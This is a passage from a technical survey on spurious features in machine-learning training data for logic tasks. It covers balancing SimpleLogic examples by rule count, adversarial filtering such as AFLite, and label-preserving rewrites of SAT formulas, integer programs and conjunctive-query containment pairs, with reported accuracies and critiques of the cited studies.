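b = (number of facts + total length of the rules) / (number of facts + number of rules).

A rule's length is its number of conditions plus one for its conclusion, and a fact counts as a rule of length 1. For example, two facts and the rules "if kind and calm, then helpful" and "if helpful, then friendly" give a branching factor of b = (2 + 3 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 1.75. Rules with many conditions are harder to apply, so a higher branching factor generally makes a positive label less likely.

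### Dropping examples at 80 rules

To balance the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues require half the examples with any given number of rules to be positive. Each rule count must also keep its share of the dataset, so that large problems don't disappear, and the dataset must keep its original size.

Dropping surplus examples balances the labels at each rule count but changes how common each rule count is. The rule-first data has 2,322 examples with 80 rules, and about 170 of them (7.3%) are negative. Keeping these and an equal number of positives leaves 339. At 38 rules the labels are already nearly even, so 6,822 of 6,860 examples remain. Problems with 38 rules were about three times as common as problems with 80 rules before the examples were dropped, and are 20 times as common afterward.

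The remedy is to generate more examples than needed and drop most of them. Suppose a fraction P of the examples at some value are positive. The rarer label then has a share of min(P, 1 − P), and balancing keeps twice that share. To end with as many examples as before, the generator must produce

k = 1 / (2 · min(P, 1 − P))

times as many. At 80 rules this gives 1/(2 × 0.073) ≈ 6.8, which matches the fall from 2,322 to 339. The most uneven value sets the cost for the whole dataset if every value is to keep its share.

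Zhang and colleagues estimated that balancing up to 110 rules would need more than 100 times the data, or about 56 million examples and 200 hours on a 40-core processor. They balanced only up to 80 rules, which covers 90% of the examples, by generating ten times the data in 20 hours. The accuracies at depth 6 were:

| Training data | Rule-first test | Balanced test | Label-first test |
|---|---|---|---|
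| Rule-first | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced rule-first | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

The ordinary network lost 7.2 points when the number of rules stopped predicting the label. Reliance on this feature probably explains most of the loss. Zhang and colleagues write that nothing else can explain it, but the network trained on balanced data also lost 2.6 points on the same test, so the balanced examples seem to be somewhat harder for other reasons. For instance, they include more negatives with many rules, and a network has to rule out many possible proofs to classify these correctly.

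The gain of almost 11 points on label-first data is better evidence that removing the feature helped, because neither network had trained on such data. A gap of 29 points remains between the balanced network's scores on rule-first and label-first problems. The experiment doesn't show whether this gap comes from other surface features, as the researchers believe, or from kinds of proof that the rule-first sampler rarely produces.

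### Balancing several features together

Zhang and colleagues argue that removing many features jointly is computationally infeasible. Their evidence is the share of positives among rule-first problems as they fix one, two and then three features:

| Fixed features | Share positive | Oversampling factor k |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 0.908 | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65–2.75 | 0.975 | 20.0 |
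| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65–2.75, 58 rules | 0.991 | 55.6 |

The formula for k gives the last two factors exactly. It gives 5.4 for the first, and the difference is due to rounding of the share. A high branching factor usually favours a negative label, but in this combination of features it occurs with more positives. One likely reason is that facts lower the average, so an example with 15 facts usually needs many rules to reach a value near 2.7. If the average rule has length 3, it needs 85.

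Drawing 55.6 times as many examples is slow but achievable, and would take about 111 hours on the same processor at the reported speed. That factor is only a lower bound, however, because other combinations of values may be more uneven. The growth is also a serious problem, since each added feature multiplied the data needed by about three. If that continued, ten features would need more than 100,000 times the data. The claim of infeasibility is therefore convincing for the method tested, which draws natural examples and discards the surplus.

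It does not apply if the data is built differently. All three features depend only on the facts and rules, so a generator could use each set of facts and rules twice, once with a provable query and once with an unprovable one. Forward chaining already determines which adjectives are provable, so the second label takes almost no extra computation. This would balance every feature of the facts and rules, including ones nobody has thought of, much as the four-formula groups do for premises and conclusions.

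Zhang and colleagues did not try such pairs, which would still leave some features that correlate with the label. An unprovable adjective is probably the conclusion of fewer rules than a provable one, so the generator would also have to match the two queries on that count and on depth. It would have to discard any problem in which every adjective is provable, which is most common when there are many rules. Dropping examples remains useful when the data cannot be rebuilt, but it balances only the features that someone has measured.

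### Later tests of rule reasoning

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) treats the SimpleLogic failure as a sign of a deeper limit. It argues that statistical training guarantees good results only on average, and only on data close to the training distribution. On this view, better sampling can reduce the problem but not solve it.

In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, M. Roy and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on SimpleLogic-style problems. They fine-tuned small models on problems of depth 0 to 7 and tested all models on depths 0 to 11, once with ordinary adjectives and once with random character strings in their place.

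| Model | Ordinary words | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 65% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 73% | 53% |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned | 71% | 61% |

Qwen3 probably scored 73% by giving the more common label most of the time, since its ranking score on ordinary words was 0.50, which is chance. GPT-5's result is much stronger because it made no errors on 7,200 problems, and a feature such as the number of rules almost never determines the label completely. At least one language model can therefore solve these problems reliably, though it was not trained the way BERT was. Roy and colleagues varied depth and vocabulary but did not compare the rule-first and label-first samplers. They also made some negatives by editing the premises, for example by replacing a premise with a similar word, which could introduce other surface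 features.

Another approach is to train a network on the steps of a solution as well as the final label. *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) added the steps of forward chaining to the SimpleLogic training data. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* reports that networks trained to write out their reasoning on satisfiability problems stayed close to perfect on formulas from different distributions, as long as the number of variables was within the training range.

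### Finding uneven features in language data

In text, every word can be a surface feature. Gardner and colleagues, who regard every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious in language understanding, propose a statistical test for such correlations. With two equally common labels, a word that occurs n times fails the test if the share of its more common label exceeds

1/2 + z/(2√n),

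where z sets how strict the test is. They correct for testing 28,000 words at once, which puts z near 5. A word that occurs 100 times then fails if its share exceeds 75%, but one that occurs 10,000 times fails at just 52.5%. The same test could audit a generator's output, though on millions of examples it would detect imbalances too small to help a classifier much.

They applied a three-label version to SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Very many words failed, including common ones such as "for" and "there". To see whether networks use such words, they gave a network trained on SNLI a single word as its entire input. Words strongly linked to a label raised that label's predicted probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than weakly linked words did. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

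Gardner and colleagues are uneasy about removing whole examples because of one word. Some words, such as "nobody" in SNLI, occur almost only with one label, so balancing them by dropping examples could remove them from the data almost entirely. The same problem occurs at 80 rules, but here there is no generator to supply more examples.

### Filtering by a classifier's success

AFLite is an automatic filter that does not require anyone to name a feature. *WinoGrande* (2019), a dataset of questions about what a pronoun refers to, introduced it, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) tested it more widely.

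1. It trains a language model on a small part of the data, which it then sets aside.
2. It uses this model to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
3. It repeatedly splits the examples at random, trains a simple linear classifier on one part, and predicts the labels of the rest.
4. It scores each example by how often these predictions were right.
5. It removes the examples with the highest scores and repeats from step 3, until few examples are easy to predict or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

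AFLite flags an example as suspect if a weak classifier can label it from its embedding alone. In a test with artificial data, Le Bras and colleagues placed two classes in concentric circles, which no linear rule can separate, and gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed their class. AFLite removed most of the points with those features. A linear classifier then failed, while one that could learn circular boundaries still worked.

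On SNLI, the filter cut the training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, fell from 92.6% on the original data to 62.6% on the filtered data, while training on a random subset of the same size gave 88.3%. Some of this drop was expected because the filter used RoBERTa's own embeddings to decide which examples were easy, but RoBERTa's accuracy also fell to 78.9% when the filter used an older, weaker model. A baseline that saw only the hypothesis dropped from 72.0% to 48.5%, still well above the one third expected from guessing. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so the filter had evidently removed some examples that were easy for legitimate reasons.

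Tests on other data are better evidence of whether filtering helps. One such test set, HANS, contains sentence pairs that share many words although the first sentence does not entail the second. For instance, "the doctor near the lawyer slept" does not entail "the lawyer slept". For these tests, Le Bras and colleagues used a milder filter that kept 182,000 SNLI examples.

| HANS test | All of SNLI | Random subset, 182,000 | Filtered subset, 182,000 |
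|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words in any order | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| Hypothesis is a run of words from the premise | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| Hypothesis is a complete phrase from the premise | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

Training on the filtered subset, which had a third of the examples, gave better results than training on the full dataset, although accuracy on complete phrases varied widely between runs. On most of the other language tests, the difference was small. Filtering also helped with photographs, but not enough to make up for the lost data. On a set of unusually difficult images, a network scored 10.4% after training on a filtered 40% of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, compared with 8.5% for a random 40% and 20.6% for the whole collection.

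For tasks with exact answers, a filter that drops easily predicted examples might remove problems with short proofs, which are easy to predict because they are easy to solve, along with problems that contain a shortcut. Juran and colleagues found that training without short proofs made a small language model answer "neutral" far too often.

### Whether balance should be the goal

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky object to treating balance as a goal in itself. They describe an arms race in which dataset builders filter out whatever current models can exploit, and larger models then solve the filtered dataset. Accuracy on HellaSWAG, a filtered test of everyday reasoning, rose from 47% to 93%, and accuracy on WinoGrande rose from 79% to 90%.

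Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that a dataset can be balanced too little or too much. For example, a small set of film reviews might contain "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a network can memorise "very good" as a positive phrase and then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs of words would remove this shortcut, but it would also remove the information needed to learn what "not" does. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn from. They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes every spurious correlation and keeps enough of the signal.

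They also think readers need some of these correlations. People usually leave most of the context unstated, so readers rely on defaults, such as that someone who receives a gift is pleased. A dataset balanced against such defaults would teach a network to ignore them. They recommend examples with richer contexts, such as negation and sarcasm, and models that can decline to answer, instead of more balancing. For example, the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the film, but a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence. They do want models to unlearn social stereotypes, and they accept that balancing can improve performance on new data.

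The two sides have partly different goals. Gardner and colleagues want data that tests whether a machine understands how words combine, but they agree that a practical review classifier benefits from single-word cues. The argument from defaults is weak for SimpleLogic, because the facts and rules contain everything needed and the adjectives have no meaning. It is also easier to avoid balancing too much in SimpleLogic, because the designer can limit balancing to surface features, such as the number of rules. In ordinary language, surface features are much harder to separate from understanding.

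### Known attributes and clusters of meaning

Recent work still treats uneven data as a central cause of shortcuts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) defines the problem as an attribute that predicts the label for more than half of the data. *MIMM-X* (2025) trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays after making the patient's sex and age predict the diagnosis. When those correlations were reversed in the test set, every existing method in the comparison except rebalancing the training data fell to about 50%. Rebalancing works only if the engineer already knows which attributes to balance.

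*SCISSOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2025) looks for imbalance in the embeddings of a pretrained network, where examples with similar meanings lie close together. If all the food reviews in a training set are positive, a classifier may learn that anything near "food" is positive and misjudge a complaint about ice cream, even if the words "ice cream" never occurred in training. The surface feature here is membership of a cluster, which counts of individual words may not reveal.

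SCISSOR groups the training examples into clusters and finds those where one label dominates. It keeps the examples in those clusters but trains a small additional network to rearrange their embeddings. Among examples with the same label, the network pulls together those from different clusters and pushes apart those from the same cluster. Examples with different labels end up furthest apart. This breaks up the clusters, so a classifier can no longer use them to predict the label.

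Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on the uneven clusters and tested them on balanced ones. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on test data like the training set. For BERT on a dataset of formal and informal sentences, training on balanced clusters reduced this gap from about 20 points to about 3. The table shows accuracy on balanced clusters after training on uneven ones. The middle column gives results for a simpler version of the method that separates examples by label and ignores clusters.

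| Model and task | No correction | Labels only | SCISSOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, formality | 70.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| BERT, restaurant and shop reviews | 81.2% | 88.6% | 90.7% |
| ViT, pneumonia in X-rays | 72.4% | 82.1% | 83.9% |
| LLaMA 3.2, formality | 89.4% | 89.4% | 89.5% |
| LLaMA 3.2, restaurant and shop reviews | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.2% |

Most of the improvement for BERT and the image network ViT came from separating the labels, and attention to clusters added 0.6 to 2.1 points. LLaMA 3.2, the largest of the language models, gained almost nothing because it had lost little accuracy on the balanced clusters.

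## Rewrites that preserve the label of any example

Dropping examples balances a dataset but makes it smaller. Rewriting makes it larger, by turning each labelled example into several others. The most convenient rewrites are valid for both classes. If f(x) is the true label of example x, such a rewrite satisfies

f(x′) = f(x) for every example x and every x′ that the rewrite can produce from x.

Each rewrite needs only one proof that it preserves the label of any example. The generator can then copy the old label to the new example without running a solver. It can also rewrite examples whose labels are unknown, which is impossible with class-specific rewrites.

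Even if a generator applies such a rewrite equally often to positives and negatives, the rewrite may affect the two classes differently. Suppose every formula in a dataset has 100 clauses, and a rewrite deletes repeated clauses. If unsatisfiable formulas contain five repeats on average and satisfiable ones contain two, they shrink to about 95 and 98 clauses. The number of clauses is now correlated with the label, which it wasn't before the rewrite. The number of repeats was already correlated with the label, but a network had to compare clauses to find them.

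### Renaming symbols

The simplest rewrite changes only the variable names. Whether one formula entails another depends on where each variable appears, not on which letter names it, so p ∧ q ⊨ q and a ∧ b ⊨ b are the same problem. For each example in their entailment training, Evans and colleagues draw a random permutation of the 26 letters and apply it to both formulas. An example with five different variables has 26 · 25 · 24 · 23 · 22 = 7,893,600 possible versions.

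Renaming variables keeps the length, the connectives and the pattern of repeated variables, so it affects both classes in the same way. For the same reason, it removes only shortcuts that depend on particular letters.

Renaming the letters in formulas raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points for the weaker networks, such as the convolutional one, and by 7 to 15 points for the networks that receive each formula already parsed into a tree. Evans and colleagues conclude that renaming helps networks learn that the letters are arbitrary, particularly networks that can already use a formula's structure.

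They renamed symbols in training but not in testing. They also removed from the test data any formula that matched a training formula up to renaming. Without that step, random renaming could have reproduced test formulas exactly during training.

Swapping x and ¬x throughout a formula also preserves its satisfiability. If a generator swaps each variable with probability 1/2, every literal is negated half the time, so the average number of negations becomes the same in both classes. The swap does not change literal imbalance, which is one of the two main cues at the threshold.

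### Six rewrites of one formula

Solvers simplify formulas before they search for an answer, and many of their simplifications are valid for every formula. Duan, Vaezipoor and colleagues (2022), in *Augment with Care*, describe six rewrites based on such steps. Their example has four clauses:

a ∧ (b ∨ c) ∧ (a ∨ ¬c ∨ d) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ ¬d).

| Rewrite | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unit propagation | The clause a forces a to be true, so delete every clause containing a, and delete ¬a from the rest | (b ∨ c) ∧ (b ∨ c ∨ ¬d) |
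| Adding a unit (the inverse) | Add the clause ¬e for a new variable e, add e to some old clauses, and add new clauses containing ¬e | ¬e ∧ (e ∨ a) ∧ (¬e ∨ a ∨ ¬b ∨ c), plus the last three original clauses |
| Pure literal elimination | b never occurs negated, so delete every clause containing it | a ∧ (a ∨ ¬c ∨ d) |
| Subsumed clause removal | Delete every clause that contains all the literals of another clause | a ∧ (b ∨ c) |
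| Resolution | Combine (b ∨ c) and (a ∨ ¬c ∨ d) into (a ∨ b ∨ d), and add it | The original formula plus (a ∨ b ∨ d) |
| Variable elimination | Replace all clauses containing c or ¬c with the clauses that resolution derives from them | a ∧ (a ∨ b ∨ d) |

Resolution is valid because c is either true or false. If c is false, b must be true to satisfy the first clause. If c is true, a or d must be true to satisfy the second. The derived clause, called the resolvent, therefore holds in every satisfying assignment.

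Variable elimination adds every resolvent on c and then deletes the clauses they came from. (In the example, the second resolvent contains both a and ¬a, so it is always true and can be left out.) Elimination cannot make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, because any assignment that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the original for a suitable value of c. If the clauses containing c are written as c ∨ A and those containing ¬c as ¬c ∨ B, the new formula contains A ∨ B for every such pair. If the assignment makes every A true, setting c to false satisfies all the deleted clauses. If it makes some A false, every B must be true, and setting c to true satisfies them.

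Only resolution and subsumed clause removal give a logically equivalent formula, meaning one with exactly the same satisfying assignments. The other four rewrites preserve only satisfiability. For example, setting a to true and b and c to false violates the original clause (b ∨ c) but satisfies the results of pure literal elimination and variable elimination. The loss of equivalence doesn't matter for a classifier that only predicts satisfiability. A network that learns to output satisfying assignments can also keep the original satisfying assignments as training answers, with e set to false after adding a unit. However, an assignment that the network outputs for a rewritten formula may need changes before it satisfies the original.

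Variable elimination can also unbalance a feature that was balanced. A variable that occurs P times without a negation and N times with one appears in P + N clauses, and eliminating it replaces them with up to P · N others. Twelve clauses become up to 36 if P and N are both six, but at most 27 if one is nine and the other three. P and N tend to differ more in random satisfiable formulas, so these should end up with fewer clauses on average than unsatisfiable formulas that started with the same number.

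### Contrastive pretraining with rewritten formulas

Duan and colleagues used the rewrites for contrastive pretraining, which lets a network learn from unlabelled formulas. A program randomly rewrites each formula twice, and the network learns to give the two versions similar representations (lists of numbers) and different formulas dissimilar ones. A simple classifier then needs few labelled examples to learn to predict the label from these representations.

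For a version i whose partner is j, the training loss is

−log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ],

where s measures the similarity of two representations, the sum covers every version in the batch except i itself, and τ is a constant, here 0.5. The loss falls as the partner becomes more similar to i than the other versions are. If rewriting changed the label of one version, the same loss would push the network to represent a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable formula alike.

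The experiments used the NeuroSAT architecture and four formula generators. SR makes pairs of formulas that differ in one literal. PR makes random 3-SAT formulas in which some variables are much more common than others. DP and PS imitate formulas from industry. Duan and colleagues pretrained a network for each combination of rewrites and fixed its weights. They then trained a linear classifier on its representations of 100 labelled formulas and tested the classifier on 10,000 others. They left out unit propagation and pure literal elimination because most of the formulas had no unit clauses or pure literals.

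For comparison, they adapted four rewrites from general work on graphs that may change the label: dropping clauses, dropping variables, adding or removing literals in clauses, and keeping only a random part of the formula. The first two columns of results give the best accuracy for each kind of rewrite, label-preserving or not. The last two compare adding resolvents with adding the same number of random clauses. In both cases, they then removed subsumed clauses.

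| Generator | Label-preserving | Label-ignoring | Resolvents | Random clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR, 10 variables | 95.1% | 54.4% | 86.4% | 55.6% |
| PR, 10 variables | 93.3% | 59.1% | 92.6% | 52.8% |
| DP, 20 variables | 86.0% | 70.0% | 84.8% | 64.7% |
| PS, 20 variables | 96.9% | 65.5% | 96.9% | 68.9% |

The comparison with random clauses rules out that adding clauses helps regardless of their content. A second experiment on SR supports this conclusion: following variable elimination with a label-ignoring rewrite lowered accuracy by 32 to 36 points, while a label-preserving one changed it by at most 1.5 points. Small differences between label-preserving rewrites mean little, however, because an appendix gives 92.2% for SR with 100 labels, three points below the figure in the table.

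Label-preserving augmentation can still leave a shortcut. When Duan and colleagues added resolvents without removing subsumed clauses, accuracy fell by 28 points on SR, 33 on PR, 7 on DP and 25 on PS. Both versions of a formula then contained all its original clauses, so the network could match them by finding the shared clauses, without learning anything about how clauses combine. This shortcut is in the pretraining task, which uses no labels. Removing subsumed clauses helps because a short resolvent often makes a longer original clause redundant, so the two versions lose different clauses.

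Removing subsumed clauses before adding resolvents, rather than after, lowered accuracy by 20 to 30 points. On PR, this was because the original formulas had no subsumed clauses, so the first step did nothing. In the other three datasets, 43% to 76% of the original clauses were subsumed, and Duan and colleagues suggest that deleting so many left too few clauses to produce varied resolvents.

### How many labels pretraining saves

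The main comparison used formulas with 40 variables. On all four datasets, pretrained networks with 100 labelled formulas matched or exceeded the best networks trained in the ordinary way on 10,000. With 10 labels, they led the next best method by 9 to 31 points. Some of the ordinary networks were trained on rewritten copies of their labelled formulas, so rewriting a small labelled set did not reduce the need for labels as much as pretraining did. Pretraining also used new unlabelled formulas, which the generator made for every batch. The method therefore reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of formulas, and it is most useful where formulas are easy to generate but take a long time to solve.

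The hundredfold reduction in labels depends on the network. With a plain graph convolutional network on small SR formulas, pretraining with 100 labels gave 73.2% accuracy, while ordinary training on 10,000 labels gave 78.8%. Pretraining was still far better with fewer labels, because ordinary training stayed close to 50% until it had more than 5,000 labels.

Li, Guo and Si (2023) found almost no benefit from contrastive pretraining in *G4SATBench*, a benchmark for neural networks on satisfiability. Accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +0.7 points. They suggest that networks of this type cannot imitate a solver's search because the search keeps changing the formula. But two features of their experiment would also have hidden a benefit. Each dataset had 160,000 labelled training formulas, which leaves little for pretraining to add. They also paired each formula with a copy that had extra clauses,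 so both versions contained all the original clauses. Duan and colleagues had lost a lot of accuracy under that same condition.

### When a rewrite does the solving

A rewrite can preserve the label and still reveal it. Resolution, for example, if repeated often enough, derives a contradiction from every unsatisfiable formula and never from a satisfiable one, so a network could predict the label just by checking for the contradiction.

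Duan and colleagues give several reasons why their rewrites fall well short of this. They eliminated only one to four variables per formula, or added resolvents equal to 10–20% of the original clauses. Their rewrites run in polynomial time, while every known exact method for satisfiability needs exponential time in the worst case. They also counted the decisions (guesses at a variable's value) that the solver CryptoMiniSat made on 1,000 formulas from each dataset before and after rewriting.

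| Average decisions, before → after | SR | PR | DP | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | 17.5 → 16.4 | 18.2 → 21.6 | 32.8 → 28.5 | 33.3 → 34.8 |
| Unsatisfiable | 13.3 → 16.4 | 12.1 → 12.6 | 0.27 → 0.36 | 7.4 → 6.9 |

The decision counts hardly changed, but this is weak evidence because the formulas were so easy. An average of 0.27 decisions means that the solver refuted at least 73% of the unsatisfiable DP formulas without guessing, so rewriting could hardly have made them easier. The argument from worst-case complexity is weak for the same reason, because it concerns large, hard formulas and these had only 40 variables. Decision counts also measure a solver's effort rather than the features a network can detect. A more direct check would be to train a simple classifier on surface features, such as the number and length of clauses, before and after rewriting, and see whether its accuracy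 rises.

The table also shows that satisfiable formulas in DP take about 33 decisions, while unsatisfiable ones take almost none. A network could do well on this dataset by learning to recognise easy contradictions and labelling everything else satisfiable.

Li and colleagues ran a solver on each formula and added up to 1,000 of the clauses it learned to the formula. Every learned clause follows from the original ones, so adding them preserves the label of both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. On SR formulas with 40 to 200 variables, NeuroSAT's accuracy rose from 78% to 100% when it was trained and tested on the extended formulas. On random 3-SAT formulas of the same size, it rose from 85% to 97%.

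Li and colleagues attribute the gain to a structure that is easier for networks to solve. But the solver had already done most of the reasoning needed to classify each formula. To refute a formula, it must derive a contradiction, so the last clauses it learns are probably short and nearly contradict each other. Networks trained on the original formulas gained much less from the added clauses, reaching about 85% on the extended SR formulas, which suggests that networks trained with the added clauses had learned to look for these near-contradictions. This rewrite also needs a full solver run, so it saves no labelling time.

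### Formulas that become too easy

Generated formulas can keep their labels and lose their difficulty. A solver needs only one contradictory set of clauses to refute a formula, and a small set is usually easy to find. *HardCore Generation* (2024) gives an example in which a large unsatisfiable formula happens to contain

(A ∨ B), (¬A ∨ B) and (A ∨ ¬B).

An unsatisfiable formula might contain the clauses (A ∨ B), (A ∨ ¬B) and (¬A ∨ B). If a generator adds (¬A ∨ ¬B), these four clauses contradict each other. The formula's label is still right, but the solver can now ignore the other clauses. The smallest contradictory set of clauses is called the core. The paper uses the term "hardness collapse" when generated formulas take less than 5% of the originals' average solving time.

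The paper's method, HardCore, prevents this by removing easy cores:

1. It extracts the core of an existing hard formula and adds random clauses to it.
2. A neural network predicts which clauses form the easiest core of the result.
3. The program adds a literal to one of those clauses. In the example, changing (A ∨ B) to (A ∨ B ∨ C) makes the four clauses satisfiable.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 as many times as there are added clauses.

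Exact tools for finding a core usually have to solve the formula first, which can take hundreds of seconds, so the network replaces them. Adding a literal weakens a clause, and the formula is certain to remain unsatisfiable only if the original hard core is unchanged. If the network misidentifies the core, the added literals could therefore make the formula satisfiable.

The researchers compared four generators on formulas from circuit design, more than 99% of which are unsatisfiable. Solving times are relative to those of the original formulas.

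| Generator | Solving time | Time to generate one formula |
|---|---|---|
| W2SAT | about 0% | 1.2 seconds |
| G2MILP | about 0% | 3.3 seconds |
| HardSATGEN | 267% | 6,441 seconds |
| HardCore | 176% | 4.3 seconds |

Adding HardCore's formulas to the training data of a model that predicts how long a solver will take reduced the model's average error by 53% with 400 original formulas and by 36% with 500. Adding W2SAT's trivial formulas gave no significant improvement. These results are for predicting solving time, not satisfiability. HardCore makes only unsatisfiable formulas, so training a satisfiability classifier with it would require satisfiable formulas from a different generator, and the network could learn to tell the two generators apart.

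*GraphBench* (2025), a collection of graph-learning benchmarks, filtered its generators' settings by difficulty, discarding any range that produced no formula the solver Kissat could solve in between 1 and 5,000 seconds. It then ran a preprocessor that removes redundant clauses and variables, so here rewriting cleans up formulas instead of producing more of them. This can remove traces of a generator, such as repeated clauses, but the formulas may then differ in length between the classes, as in the example of 95 and 98 clauses.

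### Building new formulas instead

In the most recent work on extending satisfiability data, Gal and colleagues avoid rewriting. They plant an answer in each new formula and match the other clauses to a target benchmark. They argue that standard changes to graphs are too destructive for this task because altering one connection can reverse the label. This objection holds for the label-ignoring rewrites that Duan and colleagues tested, but not for resolution or variable elimination, which preserve the label.

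Their network classified 64.0% of the easy 3-SAT formulas in *G4SATBench* correctly after training on 10,000 matched formulas, but stayed close to chance after training on unmatched planted formulas. Networks that Li and colleagues trained on solver-labelled formulas reached 94–96% on the benchmark's easy 3-SAT formulas. They had 16 times as many examples, so the gap doesn't reflect data quality alone. These formulas have only 10 to 40 variables, too few for planting to save much time.

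Gal and colleagues also added 40,000 generated formulas to the benchmark's own training data. On satisfiable test formulas of medium size, the network's predicted assignments then satisfied 95.1% of the clauses, up from 94.2%. A random assignment satisfies 87.5% of the clauses in a 3-SAT formula on average, which leaves little room for improvement, but the gain is still small for so much extra data.

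They acknowledge that networks may overfit to artefacts of the generator. Their unsatisfiable formulas all contain a trivial core of the kind HardCore removes. This core has eight clauses on three variables, which resolution reduces to four two-literal clauses, then two one-literal clauses, and then a contradiction. Eliminating those three variables would therefore expose the label of every unsatisfiable formula in the dataset, even though variable elimination preserves the label of both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas.

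### Equivalent integer programs

The same approach works for integer programs, which minimise a linear function under linear constraints and require some variables to be whole numbers. Solvers split such a problem into smaller ones by choosing a variable to branch on. A rule called strong branching is slow but reliably chooses good variables, and networks learn to imitate it, so the label is a variable rather than a class.

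Lu, Ma and Tao (2025), in *Dynamic Stratified Contrastive Learning with Upstream Augmentation for MILP Branching*, rewrite an integer program by shifting variables or reversing their signs. For example, substituting x = 5 − y turns the constraint x ≤ 3 into y ≥ 2. They prove that the solutions of the old and new programs correspond one to one, and that strong branching makes corresponding choices. If it chose x before, it now chooses y, so the generator must rewrite the label along with the problem. A second rewrite adds constraints that follow from existing ones, much as resolution does for clauses. *CAMBranch* (2024) also trained on rewritten integer programs and reported better branching decisions even with 10% of the full training data.

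Lu and colleagues rewrite only the problems near the start of a solver's search as equivalent problems, because these early problems are scarce and matter most. They also add slightly altered problems that may not keep the original label. Their network learns to separate early problems from later ones. If rewriting leaves visible traces, such as redundant constraints, the network could use them to identify the early group. Applying the equivalent rewrites to every group at the same rate would make this shortcut less reliable.

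## Expanding a small labelled seed set: the query containment experiment

A generator that knows an example's label can use class-specific rewrites, which preserve only positive labels or only negative ones, as well as rewrites that preserve any label. Yehuda and colleagues used class-specific rewrites to expand a small labelled set for query containment, where a pair of queries (p, q) is positive if q always returns everything p returns (p ⊆ q).

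Database software relies on containment when it replaces a query with a faster one, because two queries are equivalent if each contains the other. Language models now propose such replacements too. *How Can We Shrink the Family of Test Databases?* (2026) cites an industrial study in which about a third of more than 3,100 proposed rewrites changed the query's results.

### From seed pairs to 15 million examples

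Yehuda and colleagues built their training data in three steps.

1. They drew pairs (p, q) from μ, the distribution at which p ⊆ q holds about half the time, and labelled them with Vampire, a theorem prover. A prover can do this because containment is a logical statement: whatever satisfies p also satisfies q.
2. From each labelled pair, the seed, a program made 99 further pairs. At each step it applied up to three random rewrites from the list for the seed's class and copied the seed's label.
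3. They trained an LSTM on 15 million of the resulting examples. At 100 examples per seed, that is about 150,000 seeds.

The network received each pair as a sequence of tokens. The vocabulary had 42 tokens, consisting of 33 variable names, two tables, two constants and a few symbols such as "and" or brackets.

The network was 94.2% accurate on fresh data from the same procedure. Yehuda and colleagues then tested it on two sets not made by rewriting. One contained all 537,477,120 pairs in which each query has two conjunctions, and the other contained 250,000 solver-labelled pairs from μ(10, 8), in which p has ten conjunctions and q has eight. Accuracy on both sets was well below 94.2%, though they show it in a chart without exact figures. They conclude that the network exploited a property of the generation method, but do not say which one.

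The two sets need different baselines. Guessing is right about half the time on μ(10, 8), but always answering "no" is right on more than 90% of the exhaustive set, so 90% accuracy there would show no skill.

Containment is rare in the exhaustive set because it includes every combination of tables and variables, and most combinations don't fit together. Query p must name every table that q names, and this alone rules out three eighths of the pairs. Repeated variables rule out many more. Suppose, for illustration, that there are six variables to choose from and each query names both tables once. Each conjunction of q then has only one possible match in p, and p must repeat a variable wherever q does. If q has d different variables in its six places, a random p meets this condition with probability

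6^d / 6⁶ = 6^(d − 6).

The chance averages about 7% over all such q. It is higher when q names the same table twice, because both of its conjunctions can match the same one in p. But the variables the queries return must also match, which rules out more pairs.

### Why each rewrite keeps the label

The rewrites rely on a theorem that Chandra and Merlin proved in 1977, which states that p ⊆ q holds exactly when there is a homomorphism from q to p. A homomorphism here is a replacement of variables that turns every conjunction of q into one of p. Suciu (2026), in *Advanced Query Processing*, also gives an equivalent test, which treats the conjunctions of p as the rows of a small database and runs q on it.

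Take two tables R and S and the queries

p = R(a, b, c) ∧ S(a, c, d), q = R(x, y, z) ∧ S(x, u, v).

The tiny database has the row (a, b, c) in R and the row (a, c, d) in S. Query q requires a row in R and a row in S that start with the same value. These two rows both start with a, so p ⊆ q. The homomorphism maps x to a, y to b, both z and u to c, and v to d.

Merging two variables or adding a conjunction makes a query stricter, so it returns the same results or fewer. Splitting a variable (giving some of its occurrences a new name) or deleting a conjunction makes a query looser, so it returns the same results or more. As Suciu notes for deletion, mapping each variable to itself is always a homomorphism from the shortened query to the original, so the original is contained in the shortened query. The following table lists every rewrite Yehuda and colleagues allow.

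| Class | Rewrite | Why the label stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Merge two variables in p | p gains no results, so q still returns all of them |
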